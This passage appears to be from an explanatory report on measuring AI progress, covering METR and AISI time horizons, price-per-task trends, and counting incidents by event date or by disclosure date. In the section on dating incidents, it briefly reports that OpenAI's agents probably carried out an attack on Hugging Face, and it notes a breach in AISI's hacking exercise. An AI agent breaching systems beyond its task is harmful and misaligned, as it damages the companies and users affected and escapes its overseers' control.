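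A single straight line predicted progress less well than curves that allow it to speed up on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise rate.

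The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to detect a change in the trend reliably. The benchmark also gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

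This is the best evidence for a break in 2024, though it still relies partly on hindsight, because nobody fitting curves in early 2024 could have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models. The three measures that agree are also not independent, since they share many models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. An acceleration in those fields is likely, but its size is uncertain, and it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

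There is less evidence that progress has kept accelerating since then. Epoch AI describes its index as rising linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

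Reruns don't solve this. If a model solves all five of these tasks in every run, the evidence still consists of five tasks, whether it attempted each one six times or sixty. A model that could reliably solve only 55% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of being given five that it can solve.

Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR went from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than the task set grew, and in a February progress report METR (2026) already called the new set "nearly saturated".

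With so few tasks at the upper end, the result depends heavily on the fitted curve. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When it changed the data to show the model succeeding in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which pushed the 50% point toward longer tasks, where there was little data to correct it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research problems.

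The task lengths are also uncertain. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, for the same reason that the best of several scores usually is. METR calculates that allowing for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. Rerunning the evaluation would not remove these errors, because every run would use the same task lengths.

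These uncertainties matter for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours as the length of a one-month task. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview, the time until a model has a horizon that long would be:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 88.6 days | Every 130.8 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 55 hours | 5 | 7 | 10 |

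The answer ranges from 5 to 28 months, even if growth stays exponential. With a 16-hour starting point, the choice of window alone more than doubles the wait.

### A cyber trend and two results above it

AISI applies the same method to hacking tasks, with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year.

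Part of that revision could be noise in the first estimate, which used even fewer models than the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. However, this check keeps the tasks the same, and only six of them take eight hours or more, so the true uncertainty is larger than that range suggests.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. This caution is justified because a one-time jump and a steeper trend would both put these two models above the old trend line. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, and it takes results from later models to distinguish them. Those results would run parallel to the old line after a one-time jump, but keep moving away from it if the trend had become steeper.

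AISI's tasks may also be too easy to settle the matter. The longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon at all. (The models' results on the simulated networks point in the same direction but rest on ten attempts at a time.)

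### A price trend that changes direction

The choice of window can determine whether a trend goes up or down. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the price of using AI models changes at constant quality, as measured by benchmark scores. The method fits prices within a window of several months, moves the window forward one month at a time and joins the results into one series. A series with a longer window starts later because its first value requires more months of data.

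For the price of a completed task, the two windows disagree:

| Window | Period covered | Price change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 months | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The first version of the paper relied on a 7-month window and reported that the price per task had stopped falling while the price per token kept falling. With a 13-month window, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. Zhu mentioned this but set it aside because that series had only five monthly changes. The revised version withdraws the claim because both intervals include zero.

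More months of the same data might not have helped. Reasoning models use many tokens per task, so the price of a task depends on token use as well as the price per token. But Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months, so the series can't show whether a model's token use changed.

The trend in the price per token has firmer support, but its size also depends on the dates. The first version reported a fall of 52% a year up to August 2026. Ending the window in July reduces this to 40%, and starting it a month later as well reduces it to 35%. Zhu dropped August because its prices came from a different source. Among 203 models with prices in both months, the median change was zero, so the apparent fall in August came from the change of source. That is a good reason to drop August, but Zhu acknowledges moving the end of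 the window after seeing the August result.

Excluding six suspect benchmarks from Zhu's quality scale left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but slowed the estimated fall in prices. The slowdown was not statistically significant under the method Zhu had planned to use. A trend depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so a stable ranking in a capability index like Epoch AI's doesn't show that an acceleration is real.

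### From four incidents to nine

Trends in risk often rest on counts of incidents. Suppose AI agents cause four security incidents in one month and nine in the next. If the incidents are independent and the rate is constant, each of the 13 is equally likely to fall in either month, like a coin landing heads or tails. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{13} \approx 0.27$$

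Suppose an analyst counts 4 incidents in one month and 9 in the next. An unchanged rate would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. The 95% interval for the second month's rate runs from 0.63 to 10 times the first month's, so the counts don't rule out a tenfold increase either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the analyst would need about 70 incidents over the two months. Counts of 40 and 90 would leave almost no doubt that the rate had risen, provided the incidents were independent.

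Incidents often aren't independent, as AISI's hacking exercise showed. If they come in groups of about three with a common cause, 13 incidents provide roughly as much information as four or five independent ones.

A rising number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that each system has become more dangerous. If agents cause four incidents in a million sessions one month and nine in 2.5 million the next, the rate falls from 4 to 3.6 per million. The total harm may still have grown, but a developer who wants to know whether the agents behave better also needs the number of sessions, which companies rarely publish.

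### When an incident happened and when people heard of it

Two breaches from tests in the summer of 2026 show how the choice of date changes a count. The first was an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* followed in August, and METR's *Featured Research* page lists METR's investigation of the agents' behaviour under 26 August. AISI noticed the second breach, which occurred in its own hacking exercise, in late July and reported it in August.

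Counting AISI's breach in the month the institute noticed it, the two incidents give these totals:

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| By date of event | 2 | 0 |
| By date of disclosure | 1 | 1 |

Breaches stopped in August if counted by the date they happened, but continued at the same rate if counted by the date they were disclosed. A count made at the end of July would have included only one breach for that month. Two breaches are too few to establish a trend, but the same problem affects much larger counts.

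Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Programmers may have introduced many of these flaws years earlier, so the jump is evidence that people are finding flaws faster, probably with the help of AI, rather than that software became less secure in June.

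Counts by date of event avoid this confusion, but their latest months are always incomplete. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and companies disclose half of them by the end of the same month, another 30% a month later and the rest a month after that. At the end of September, the record looks like this:

| Month of event | Incidents that happened | Known at the end of September | Share disclosed by then | Corrected estimate |
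|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| August | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| September | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 |

The number of known incidents appears to have halved in two months because some recent incidents are not yet known. Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease, and correct for it by dividing each count by the share of cases they expect to know about by then. This removes the false decline but leaves the estimates for the latest months uncertain. If incidents are independent, September's estimate of 10 has a standard error of about 4.5, compared with 3.2 for a complete count of 10.

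The correction also assumes that companies disclose incidents as quickly as they did in the past. If a new law makes them disclose 80% of incidents in the month they occur, eight of September's ten incidents will be known by the end of the month. Dividing eight by the old share of 50% would then give an estimate of 16 incidents, a false rise of 60%.
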